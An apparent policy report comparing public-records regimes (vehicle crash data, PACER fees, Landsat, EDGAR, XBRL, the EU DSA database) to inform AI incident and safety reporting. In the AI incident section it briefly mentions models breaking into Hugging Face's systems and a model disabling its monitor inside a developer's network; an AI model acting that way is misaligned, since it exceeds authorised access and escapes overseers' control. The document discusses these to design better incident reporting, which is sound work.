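The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has also published disengagement reports, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites these alongside the collision reports. A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves automated mode because the system fails or the test driver takes over. The count is a poor measure of safety because a careful driver who takes over early can record more disengagements than a careless one who waits too long. Companies may also disagree about whether to count precautionary takeovers, and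 a fleet that practises on difficult streets will look worse than one that stays on easy roads. Most disengagements no longer occur once a company removes the test driver.

A new California law, SB 1246, covers events that neither kind of report captures well, such as a stalled robotaxi blocking an ambulance. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), from 1 July 2028 companies must send the department records every quarter on crashes, immobilised vehicles, obstructions, requests from emergency officials and how quickly technicians arrived. The department must publish quarterly statistics for each manufacturer.

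Unlike California's anonymised AI totals, these figures will let readers compare companies by name. But they will be summaries, so researchers may be unable to tell a two-minute obstruction from a two-hour one. The Legal 500's account does not list mileage among the required records, so fleets of different sizes could still be hard to compare.

### What would work for AI incidents

Several parts of the federal system would suit AI incidents with little change, including the named list of companies, the numbered reports, the version history and the rule that everything is public except three fields. The definition of a crash would be especially useful to copy. NHTSA says it made the definition broad and objective to limit subjective judgement. Before filing, a carmaker doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash, whereas the states' test for deceptive models depends on the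 developer's judgement. A more objective test would be whether a model had entered a computer, network or account that its developer had not authorised it to use.

Other strengths of the crash data come from the frequency of crashes and the way exposure to them can be measured. NHTSA expects about 5,400 initial reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on driver assistance. Known AI incidents are far fewer, so a single unusual month could change a developer's apparent record. The mile is a natural, if imperfect, unit of exposure for crashes, but AI incidents have no agreed equivalent. An hour in which an agent drafts emails is hardly comparable to an hour in which it tries to break into a server, and no large body of police records shows how often human employees do the same things.

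Crashes are also physical events that other people record. NHTSA checks companies' filings against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Teoh and colleagues could reasonably assume that no company had hidden a fatal self-driving crash, because journalists would have covered it. Insurers also keep records, and Jang cites a 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues that used liability claims to reach similarly favourable conclusions about Waymo. Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's models broke into it, but if a model disables its monitor inside its developer's own network, the only evidence may be in files that the developer controls. A public spreadsheet of AI incidents would therefore need audits or protected employee reports to show what was missing from it.

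AI incident reports would need more redaction than crash reports, because a crash narrative rarely helps anyone cause another crash. The state could apply NHTSA's bracket rule to them. The developer would mark the words that describe an unrepaired flaw, and the state would publish the rest.

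## Fees for access: court records, satellite images, company filings and technical standards

NHTSA's crash files and the safety reports on AI companies' websites are free to read. Other public records have carried fees. Where those fees later fell, researchers could compare how people used the records before and after, and they have studied this closely for satellite images and company filings. The US federal courts still charge for their records and are about to charge more.

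### What a study of court cases costs

The federal courts put their case files online through PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records). Readers pay 10 cents a page for documents and for docket sheets, which list everything filed in a case. U.S. Courts' *Electronic Public Access Fee Schedule* (2019) caps the charge for a single docket sheet or brief at $3, the price of 30 pages, but does not cap the charge for transcripts. Each search costs another 10 cents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative and Judicial Developments Affecting Public Access to Court Electronic Records (PACER)*, but the judiciary waives the bill of anyone who owes $30 or less in a quarter. Only about 25 percent of users pay in a given quarter.

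PACER's price for court records will rise to 12 cents a page on 1 January 2027. PACER's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026) says the increase will last five years and is the first since 2012, when the fee went from 8 cents to 10. The quarterly waiver threshold will rise to $40.

These sums are trivial for someone following one lawsuit, but a researcher studying how judges treat a type of claim may need thousands of cases. Suppose the researcher already has the numbers of 10,000 cases, so doesn't need to search for them, and buys a 10-page docket sheet, a 20-page complaint and a 45-page motion to dismiss for each case.

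| Item | Pages charged per case | 10,000 cases at 10 cents | 10,000 cases at 12 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docket sheet | 10 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Complaint | 20 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Motion to dismiss | 30, because of the cap | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| Total | 60 | $60,000 | $72,000 |

At the current price, the cap saves the researcher $15,000 on the motions. The waiver saves nothing, because it applies only to quarterly bills of $30 or less. A researcher who stayed within that limit could download 300 pages a quarter and would need 500 years to download all the motions.

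Complete case files would cost more. Pah, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) estimate in *How to build a more open justice system* that a single case can cost $10 or more and all the cases from one year would cost millions of dollars.

### What court researchers could not study

Pah and colleagues wanted to know whether judges apply the same standard when people who can't afford the filing fee, then $400, ask the court to waive it. They needed only the docket sheets, which record each request and usually its outcome, but the sheets for all cases filed in 2016 cost more than $100,000. The team could afford them because it had a $1 million grant from the National Science Foundation, according to Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school.

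Courts assign cases at random to the judges within a district, so judges in the same district should approve similar shares of requests. If they all applied the same standard, about 5 percent would still differ significantly from their colleagues by chance. Pah and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent did. In one district, approval rates ranged from below 20 percent to above 80 percent. The team presented the findings to a group of judges responsible for their district's local rules, who were interested in using the data to improve their decisions.

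Few outside researchers could afford to repeat this work for another year or question. The judiciary publishes a free database with basic facts about each case, such as its subject and how it ended, but answering many questions requires the text of the dockets and filings. Pah and colleagues want the public to be able to find out, for example, how often police officers invoke qualified immunity, a defence that shields officials from some lawsuits. Commercial legal services have bought many of the records, but they charge their own fees and prohibit bulk downloads.

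Researchers can ask the courts to exempt them from PACER fees. PACER's *Fee Exemption Request for Researchers* says that requests should be limited in scope and that the records should not be for commercial use or redistribution on the internet. PACER (2025) asks applicants to estimate how many cases and documents they need, give an end date and say whether they will use software to download the files. Each court decides for itself. After two professors applied in July 2020, the federal court in Massachusetts refused because it considered their download software a security risk, though the other New England district courts they asked had agreed. Guidance from U.S. Courts lists members of the media among those whom courts should not exempt.

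The ban on redistribution also prevents other researchers from checking a study against the records unless they pay for them or win their own exemption, even though the records are in the public domain.

RECAP is a free tool that lets users share documents they have bought from PACER. EFF, a digital rights group, describes it as software that looks for free copies of PACER documents and helps to build an alternative database. The non-profit Free Law Project maintains the archive. RECAP saves readers money when someone else has already bought the document they need. But people buy documents from cases that interest them, so the collection is not a random sample, and famous lawsuits are presumably easier to find than routine debt claims. Pah and colleagues judged RECAP's coverage too low for systematic research.

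Court records obtained under a fee exemption can't be used to fill gaps in free public access. Above the Law's *Nonprofit Forced To Delete Thousands Of Court Documents* (2022) reports that Free Law Project had to delete thousands of files because a researcher had obtained them under such an exemption.

### The lawsuit over excessive fees

In 2016 three non-profit groups sued the government on behalf of PACER users. They argued that the law allowed the judiciary to charge only what it cost to provide the records, and that the judiciary was spending the fees on other things, including flat-screen televisions for jurors, according to Courthouse News. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that the fees could pay for operating the electronic records system but not for unrelated court technology, according to AIPLA's *Federal Circuit Affirms Limits on How Government Uses PACER Fees* (2020).

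The case settled for $125 million, including $100 million for refunds, according to *National Veterans Legal Services Program et al v. the United States* (2024), a page by NCLC, one of the plaintiffs. A judge gave final approval in March 2024. One class member appealed, but the Federal Circuit upheld the settlement in March 2026, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions & Orders* (2026). The judges noted that hundreds of thousands of users would get back all or most of what they had paid over eight years. In June, Mealey's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing After Upholding PACER Class Settlement* (2026) reported that the court had refused to reconsider.

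The refunds came too late to help a researcher who had dropped a project because of the cost, and they did not lower the price. The judiciary announced the increase to 12 cents later that June. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026) reports that the fees bring in about $147 million a year and that a more secure case management system will cost $700 million to $800 million over six years. If people bought as many pages as before, the 20 percent increase would raise at most about $29 million a year, which over five years is roughly a fifth of the project's cost.

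### Satellite images before and after the price fell

Landsat, an American satellite programme, has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. Scientists use its images to study changes such as deforestation and the growth of cities. In 1985 the government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and prohibited buyers from sharing the data. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) estimate that a typical study of three places at two dates cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it, or less if a colleague already had some of the images.

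Landsat images became free in 2008. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads then rose substantially, scientific and practical uses expanded rapidly, and the policy encouraged similar ones elsewhere, including in the European Copernicus programme. NASA's *Open Data* calls the release "a foundational shift" in how people obtain and share such data. But downloads are a weak measure of benefit, since people will download free files they never use.

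Nagaraj and colleagues instead counted published research, and studied the 1995 change rather than the free release. They collected about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors, running up to 2005, and used software to find the places named in titles and abstracts. The number of Landsat papers had stopped growing under private ownership, then grew quickly after 1995. The number of papers in earth and environmental science as a whole showed no similar change in growth.

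That pattern could still have had another cause, such as the spread of the internet or growing interest in the environment. To separate the effect of access from such trends, the researchers used chance differences in Landsat's coverage. Each Landsat image covers a fixed block of land about 115 miles across, and by 1985 clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with many good images and others with few. Cheaper images should help research on the well-covered blocks most, because there are more images of them to buy, whereas general trends should affect both kinds of block.

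The researchers therefore compared the change in publications about well-covered blocks with the change for poorly covered ones, a method called difference-in-differences. Invented numbers show how it works:

| Blocks | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 well covered | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| 100 poorly covered | 8 | 14 | +6 |

The method treats the increase of 6 as growth that would have happened anyway and attributes the other 24 papers to better access. The well-covered blocks started with more papers, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the method compares only changes. The estimate would be too high if scientific interest in those places had been about to grow faster for some other reason.

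Nagaraj and colleagues use this method to estimate that better access tripled the number of papers about well-covered blocks, relative to the others, and multiplied the number of highly cited papers by six. The probability that anyone published about a block in a given year rose by about half. These increases start from a low base, since the average block had 0.15 papers a year and highly cited papers were so rare that six times as many is still a small number. The estimates compare the two groups of blocks and do not measure the growth of Landsat research worldwide.

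The results held up when the researchers excluded China, where science was growing fast, and when they used only comparison blocks with at least five images. They also compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in the earth and environmental sciences and again found a disproportionate rise. The study can't separate the effects of the lower price and the permission to share, because both began in 1995. Sharing may have mattered more, since $15,000 would still have been too much for many scientists.

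### Who published, and about which places

Growth in Landsat research after 1995 came mostly from scientists with less money. Publications rose faster at universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world than at the top 50, and faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. Many authors in South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China used Landsat for the first time.

The newcomers also studied different places and subjects. Papers without any author from the expensive years introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 in papers that had at least one such author. Much of that difference arose because newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was still 15 percent more likely to introduce a new location. Newcomers also tended to work closer to home. Outside the United States, they were on average 3,196 kilometres from the new places they studied, while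 established Landsat users would have been 5,799 kilometres away. One example is a paper from China on a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan province, a subject Western scientists might well have ignored.

These findings about people and places are less certain than the estimate of the number of papers. Nagaraj and colleagues call the geographic results descriptive because they did not come from the comparison between well-covered and poorly covered blocks. Science was expanding in China and other countries during the 1990s anyway. But the explanation is plausible, and it implies that a count of papers alone would understate the harm a fee does. If only wealthy institutions can buy a record, they will ask the questions that interest them, and nobody will notice the questions that others would have asked.

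Something similar could happen with AI safety records. Established research groups would probably buy them even at a high price. A regional newspaper or a university in a small country might have a question those groups had not thought to ask, such as whether a developer had tested its safeguards in the local language.

### Company filings go online

American public companies must file accounts and other reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Until 1993 they sent paper copies, which the public could read in rooms in Washington, New York and Chicago. The SEC then introduced EDGAR, an electronic filing system, and from January 1994 anyone with an internet connection could read the filings at no extra charge.

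The SEC moved companies onto EDGAR, its electronic filing system, in ten groups between April 1993 and May 1996. During that period, some companies' filings were online while others' were still on paper, so researchers could compare the two groups to help separate the effect of online access from that of market-wide changes, such as a stock market boom. Gao and Huang (2018), in *Informing the Market*, used this schedule to test whether cheap information encourages outsiders to do more analysis of their own or discourages them because there is less to gain from analysing what everyone already has.

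They found more analysis:

| Outcome after a company joined EDGAR | Estimated change | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts following the company | 0.234 more | Average of 2.488 |
| Accuracy of analysts' forecasts | 13.2% of the average | 1.5% of a standard deviation |
| How well individual investors' buying predicted the share's return over the next year | 1.65 percentage points more for a one-standard-deviation increase in buying | Returns had a standard deviation of about 50 points |

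The number of analysts rose by about 9 percent on average. The improvement in forecasts is tiny compared with the normal variation between companies, although it looks large as a share of the average. The third row covers whether ordinary investors became better informed. Their purchases after an earnings announcement predicted later returns better once a company's filings were online. Investors who had traded over the internet accounted for most of this effect, though they were only 12 percent of the sample, which makes it more likely that EDGAR was the cause.

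The SEC did not assign companies to the groups at random, and larger companies may have differed from smaller ones in other ways. Gao and Huang therefore matched each company that had joined EDGAR to a similar one that had not, and ran the same test on a period before EDGAR existed. The effects remained after matching and did not appear in the earlier period. The figures come from a draft and may differ from those in the version published in 2020.

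### When free release has costs

Gomez, in *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure Dissemination on Information Asymmetry Among Investors*, used the same schedule and found that EDGAR widened the information gap between sophisticated investors and others, especially for companies with long, complex filings and few analysts. Anyone could open the filings, but professionals were better able to understand them. This is consistent with Gao and Huang, because individual investors can learn more from free filings even if professionals gain more from them.

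AI system cards are also long and complex, so Gomez's result is a warning for the states that rely on free posting.

A second drawback affected the companies. Managers learn from their own companies' share prices, which reflect what outsiders have found out about the market, competitors and customers. When filings are free, outsiders may do less research of their own, so managers may learn less from the price. *More is Less* tested this by measuring how closely companies' investment followed Tobin's q, roughly the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. That link weakened by 36.9 percent after a company's filings appeared on EDGAR.

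This is a large change, but companies raised more equity and invested more once their filings were widely available. The change does not show that they made worse decisions overall. The loss of learning was greatest in fast-growing companies, where outside knowledge is probably most valuable.

That drawback depends on share prices and has little bearing on safety reports. Outside evaluators of AI could conceivably respond in a similar way, running fewer tests of their own because developers publish so many. But outside test results are already scarce, and the developers' reports leave evaluators plenty to test.

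EDGAR changed the price and speed of access but not the form of the documents. In a separate reform, the SEC later required companies to tag the figures in their accounts so that software could read them.

### Free reports that refer to paid standards

A reader can open an AI company's framework for free but may need to pay to check it. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects failures. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard.

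ISO offers a free preview of a standard's scope and definitions but sells the requirements. Anyone who wants to know what a certified company has promised has to buy the text or find a library that has it. If each standard costs $200, a newspaper checking claims against ten of them would spend $2,000. Copyright usually prevents the buyer from posting the relevant clauses next to the company's statements. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework covers some of the same topics and is free to read and reuse.

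A reader who buys ISO/IEC 42001 can still check only part of a company's claim to be certified under it. Certification covers the company's management process, not the safety of a particular model, and companies do not normally publish the auditor's full report.

The objection to charging is stronger for European standards, because some of them have legal force. When the Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. The AI Act uses this system too, so a company's high-risk hiring software could be presumed to comply because it follows a standard that a rejected applicant would have to pay to read.

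### The Public.Resource.Org ruling

Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The EU's lower court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the EU Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 5 March 2024.

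The Court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. People must be able to read the law to know their rights and obligations, and a buyer may want to check whether a toy meets the standard. The public interest in disclosure therefore outweighed the commercial harm.

The ruling concerned requests under the EU's access-to-documents law, so it did not order anyone to post every standard online. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. Obtaining a copy under that law does not by itself give the reader permission to republish it. In late 2024 ISO and IEC sued the Commission over the release of European standards that incorporate their texts. European committees often adopt international standards, so the dispute could affect standards for AI as well as toys.

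Once the Commission lists an AI standard in the Official Journal, a researcher will have a strong claim to read it. Companies' use of ISO/IEC 42001 does not make it a harmonised standard, so the ruling gives no right to read that text. The ruling is also of little help to someone requesting a confidential model report from the AI Office. The same exception for commercial interests applies, but the Court relied on the standards being part of the law, and a company's report on its own model is not.

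### Who should pay for public records

Court records would still be expensive to maintain if access were free. Judge Robert Conrad, the director of the US courts' administrative office, called the increase in PACER fees "a last resort" and said the courts could not pay for a secure system without it. Congress has authorised the judiciary to charge users for this purpose. Charging users has some appeal because most people who look up an occasional case pay nothing, while businesses that profit from the records pay the most. In 2015, 1 percent of PACER accounts produced 75 percent of the revenue.

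*Price Gouging Meets Chutzpah* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Fix the Court, objects that opening a filing costs the courts a tiny fraction of a cent. That is the cost of supplying one more page, whereas the judiciary wants to recover the cost of the system that receives, stores and protects all the filings. The courts would need that system even if no outsider read a page, which is a good reason not to charge readers for it. Pah and colleagues add that congressional records and federal agencies' documents are already free, and see no reason to treat the courts differently.

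Fees for PACER, the US federal courts' online records system, have lasted because the courts rely on the revenue, which made up about 2 percent of the judiciary's budget in 2019. The courts won't give up the money unless Congress replaces it, and Congress has not wanted to.

Another argument for fees is that free access would be a windfall for the large legal-data companies, which are probably among the big payers now. R Street Institute's *The federal judiciary should allow free access to public court records* replies that the present system favours these companies, because small competitors can't afford to build their own collections. Both points can be true, since a large company would save money on downloads but lose some of its advantage over new entrants.

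Letting researchers in for free while still charging companies would directly forgo little revenue, since academics accounted for only about 3 percent of PACER use in 2015. But if a university posted the files so that others could check its work, companies could copy them too, and the fees would collapse. This is why exemptions come with a ban on redistribution. An exemption therefore saves researchers money but doesn't let them build a shared dataset without threatening the revenue.

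The U.S. Senate's *Open Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill two senators introduced in June, would change who pays for access to court records. It would require a single system with bulk access, a programming interface, permanent web addresses and a standard citation for every decision, normally within five years. Federal agencies would keep paying what they now pay for PACER. If that did not cover the cost, people who file lawsuits would pay more, unless they certify an income below $250,000.

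While building the system, the courts would charge extra to anyone outside government who owed $25,000 or more in fees in a quarter or used bulk access. The researcher with 10,000 cases would reach that threshold by spending $60,000 in one quarter, but not by spreading the purchases evenly over three. That clause of the bill has no stated exception for research, so the people the bill is meant to help could temporarily pay more. Higher filing fees could also discourage some people from suing.

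Free access might also leave a service with less money to promote its data or train users. Nagaraj and colleagues take this possibility seriously because Landsat's private operator had marketed the images heavily. But research stagnated during those years and grew after the price fell.

Sales of standards help fund the organisations that coordinate the drafting, and suddenly losing that income could slow work that is already late. Companies, universities or public bodies pay the salaries of most of the experts who write the standards. Governments could compensate the standards bodies for the limited set of standards that have legal effects and leave the rest on sale.

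The AI laws mostly avoid this conflict because New York and Illinois charge the companies their laws cover, not the people who read the published reports. The charges stay the same however many people download the reports or post copies, so the states have no financial reason to restrict either. There are so few documents to store that a free register with bulk downloads would add little to what the companies pay.

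## Structured filing at scale: company accounts and Europe's content-moderation database

California, New York and Illinois set no schema for published AI safety reports, so nobody can yet observe how developers would fill one in. Researchers have studied what filers entered under two older mandates that did set one. American companies have had to tag their accounts so that software can read them since 2009, and online platforms in the European Union have had to send their content-moderation decisions to a public database since 2023.

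### How a tag works

EDGAR made company filings free to read online, but software could not reliably distinguish revenue from the other numbers in them. The SEC therefore required companies to tag their figures in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), phasing in the rule over three years. Each tag labels a number with a standard name from a published dictionary, along with the company, period and unit.

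Suppose an invented company, Acme, prints "412" next to the word "Sales" in a table headed "in millions of dollars". Its tagged record would contain:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard name | Revenues |
| Company | Acme's SEC filer number |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 412,000,000 |

A program can now collect every record named "Revenues" for 2025 and rank thousands of companies by revenue, even if their own tables use different words for it.

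When the dictionary has no suitable name, a company may invent one. Acme could tag the same figure "AcmeCloudAndSupportSales". The file would still be valid, but software couldn't compare the figure with those of other companies. In the early years companies created many custom tags that duplicated standard ones. They also made many errors, and readers needed a lot of financial knowledge to find and correct them. For instance, if Acme had entered 412 instead of 412,000,000, a program would have ranked it among the smallest companies in the country.

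Companies first submitted the tagged data in a separate file. A later format, Inline XBRL, embeds the tags in the web page that people read (CFA Institute, 2018). An AI developer could tag a system card the same way, which would meet Illinois's requirement without a second document.

### Who gained from tagged accounts

Blankespoor, Miller and White reported in 2014 that bid-ask spreads around annual reports had widened for companies that adopted XBRL tagging, compared with companies that had not. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share, and dealers widen it when they fear that the other party knows more than they do. Trading volume also fell, especially in small trades, which suggests that small investors had become more cautious. This early evidence was the opposite of what one would expect from tagging, which should help small investors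 most because large ones could already pay people to copy figures out of filings.

This was probably because only large investors had the software and staff to use the new files. But the three researchers studied the first year after adoption, when errors were most common, and saw signs that the effects were fading. Other work on trading found that investors responded badly to XBRL filings in the first two years of the phase-in but well in the third.

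Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that, after the mandate, small investment institutions improved more than large ones at picking stocks around annual reports.

The two findings are compatible because a small fund is a professional investor that can buy a data feed or hire a programmer, while a person trading from home usually can't. Tagging seems to have helped readers who had some technical skill but little money for manual work. University groups and non-profits are the nearest equivalents among readers of AI safety reports. A local reporter would probably still need someone else to turn the data into a searchable page.

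### Writing for software

Companies also put more numbers in the footnotes to their accounts after the SEC's detailed rules required them to tag individual numbers there, according to Blankespoor (2019), *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*. The tagging rules had not changed what companies had to disclose. An earlier draft, Blankespoor (2012), *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, therefore interprets the increase as a response to investors being able to process footnotes more easily, which gave companies more reason to add information to them.

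This suggests that structured filing need not lead companies to disclose as little as possible, but the same may not hold for AI developers. Investors can reward a company that is easier to analyse by paying more for its shares, while a developer that publishes more results on dangerous capabilities may attract mainly criticism. Additional figures are also not always more informative, since a company that knows software will read its report can choose ones that look good in a ranking.

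### The dispute over small companies

The cost of tagging has been controversial because much of it is fixed. A cost of $10,000 a year would be negligible for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it would be half a percent of revenue for one with $2 million. In 2014 a House of Representatives committee backed a five-year exemption for companies with revenue below $250 million, roughly 60 percent of US public companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016). The full House passed a reintroduced version in February 2016, and the White House threatened a veto. CFA Institute's *Structured Data* (2018) describes a later bill that would have exempted newly public companies below a revenue limit and, temporarily, some other small companies.

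Opponents of the mandate also argued that investors in small companies did not use the files. *Are XBRL files being accessed?* set out to test this claim by using the SEC's access logs for 2012 to 2015 to count how often people opened the tagged and ordinary versions of filings. The count misses people who used the SEC's combined data sets instead of opening individual companies' files. Small companies may also need tags more than large ones do, because few analysts read their reports and an investor may find them only through a program that searches every company at once.

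An exemption for 60 percent of companies would have ended that kind of search. The AI laws have less reason to include such an exemption, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, for which the cost of a data file is trivial.

### A public record of each moderation decision

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, applies a schema to far more records. When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must explain the decision to the user in a "statement of reasons". It must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

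Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU began filing in September 2023, and other platforms had to file from February 2024. By February 2025 the database held more than 26 billion statements, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*.

Most statements come from software. European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the fields, which fall into three groups:

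| Group | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Always required | Ground (illegal, or against the platform's terms); category of violation; type of content; dates of the content and the decision; countries affected; who raised the problem; whether detection and decision were automated; a description of the facts; the platform's own ID for the statement |
| Required in some cases | The restriction imposed (at least one of four kinds); the law or contract term and an explanation of how the content broke it |
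| Optional | Further categories; keywords that narrow the category; language; a link to the rule; whether content that broke the terms was also illegal |

The database checks each statement on arrival and rejects any that lacks a required field, has an ID that the platform has already used, or contains a value outside the permitted list, such as "maybe" for whether a decision was automated. A platform can send 100 statements at once, but if one is faulty, the database rejects them all.

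These checks can't tell whether a statement is informative. Suppose a platform removes a video that dares viewers to hold their breath until they faint. The database would accept either of these statements:

| Field | Minimal statement | Informative statement |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions | Protection of minors |
| Keyword | Blank | Unsafe challenges |
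| Language | Blank | Polish |
| Link to the rule | Blank | Address of the platform's policy on dangerous challenges |
| Facts | The content violated our terms | The video dares viewers to hold their breath until they faint |

Readers can search recent statements on the database's website, see totals on a dashboard, or download a file for each day. The daily files come in a full version and a light one without the long text fields, according to the European Commission. Since February 2025, researchers have also been able to query the database through a programming interface. The European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024) limits the website search to the past six months, but older statements remain available in the daily files. The dashboard can't break totals down by country or language, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so anyone who wants figures for one country, such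 as Poland, has to use the downloads or the programming interface.

The daily files are too large for most people to handle. *EU DSA*, an independent website, used the Commission's free software to reduce about four terabytes of them to monthly counts for each platform, which people can now use on a laptop. The website could do this because the raw files are free to download and reuse.

### What the first audits found

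Two teams studied the early data. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed every statement from ten days in November 2023, about 131 million from social networks, shops, app stores and travel services. They compared the schema with the legal text, counted how platforms filled each field, and examined the wording of the free-text fields. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms, covering the database's first 100 days. They also checked the statements against the platforms' mandatory periodic transparency reports.

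Platforms mostly skipped the optional fields. In Kaushal's sample, the link to the rule was blank in 99.9 percent of statements. None of the eight social networks gave the language of the content, although they sell advertising by language and presumably know which language a post is in. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83 percent of its statements, but the keyword was always "other". YouTube explained that it had not finished matching its own rules to the Commission's list.

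The required description of the facts was hardly better. Google Shopping, which filed more than half of the statements in Kaushal's sample, used one standard paragraph in 99.5 percent of them. TikTok used a single sentence in 98.5 percent. Facebook and Instagram alternated between two sentences, one for content and one for accounts. The exception was AliExpress, a shopping site, which told some sellers, for example, that they had chosen the wrong brand name for a product, a mistake they could correct.

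Platforms also often used catch-all values. The most common category on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn was "scope of platform service", which included nudity, age limits, language requirements and banned goods. A platform that removed a sexual image could file it there or under pornography. Two platforms with different totals for pornography may therefore have removed the same material and labelled it differently.

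Kaushal and colleagues also found that platforms based 99.8 percent of decisions on their own terms and 0.2 percent on the law. The 99.8 percent figure comes from the field for the ground of the decision, which is separate from the field for its category, so a statement can cite the platform's terms and still have a specific category such as self-harm. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) mistakenly treats the figure as the share of statements in a catch-all category.

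The comparison with the platforms' own reports turned up contradictions:

- X stated in its report that it had automated 36.5 percent of its actions on content and 74.3 percent of those on accounts. None of its statements in the database recorded any automation.
- TikTok's report put automatic removals at 45 percent of content other than advertisements, while the database showed 95 percent.
- Facebook and Instagram described removing most content automatically, but did not mark a single decision as fully automated.
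- Snapchat recorded a few hundred notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that EU countries officially appoint, before any country had appointed one. It had an internal programme with the same name.

Some of these have innocent explanations. The reports covered earlier periods than the database, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may call a decision partly automated because its staff check the software's general accuracy. The Snapchat error looks like an honest mistake. X's entries are harder to excuse, because it labelled 99.8 percent of the content it had acted on as "synthetic media", such as AI-generated images, and recorded every decision as made on the day the content appeared, supposedly without any automation.

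The Commission's schema was partly to blame. It had no way to record that a platform had acted against an account instead of a post, so platforms chose "other" and typed in their own labels. It also had no field for how a user could appeal, although the DSA requires platforms to give users that information.

### What the 2025 changes repaired

On 1 July 2025 the Commission revised the schema and introduced common templates for the platforms' periodic reports. Earlier reports differed so much in format that readers had to compare them by hand. The new rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), also require the largest platforms to keep each report for at least five years, and any corrected version must be clearly labelled and dated. California has no comparable rule for AI developers' transparency reports.

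The revised schema added categories for cyber violence and for misleading information to consumers, among others. The Commission kept the biggest catch-all but renamed it from "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and the keywords that would narrow it are still optional. ITIF, a technology policy institute, was still objecting to the old label that October. In *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), ITIF also asks the Commission to split "illegal or harmful speech" into two categories, because readers can't tell whether the removed speech was illegal.

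The catch-all may have grown in one respect. The revision dropped the separate category for pornography, and Ranucci and colleagues note that the keyword for adult sexual material now belongs to the catch-all. A platform that removes legal pornography and leaves the keyword blank would presumably now file a statement with no information about the content. Anyone plotting removals over time would see pornography disappear in July 2025 and "other" violations rise. Careful readers should at least be able to learn of the change from the Commission's published table, which matches old labels to new ones.

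Ranucci and colleagues also identify a logical flaw in the schema. Content that breaks a platform's rule on scams also violates its terms, so both categories apply, and the schema gives no rule for choosing between them. They tried to measure the overlap by having a language model sort the published rules of 31 services into the Commission's categories, and it assigned the catch-all in 21 percent of cases. The flaw is clear from the schema itself, but the 21 percent figure deserves little weight because, when one of the researchers checked a sample, only about 30 percent of the model's specific labels matched the researcher's own.

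The common templates made a much larger check possible. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared all 630 million statements that the eight social networks filed in the second half of 2025 with the networks' new reports. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, according to each source. The two counts should be about the same.

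| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
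| X | None | 20.9 million |

The first three platforms' reports match their database filings fairly well. YouTube reported about 175 times as many actions as it filed in the database, although its separate figures for advertisements agreed closely. For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat filed 1.76 million statements in the database but reported 2,961 actions.

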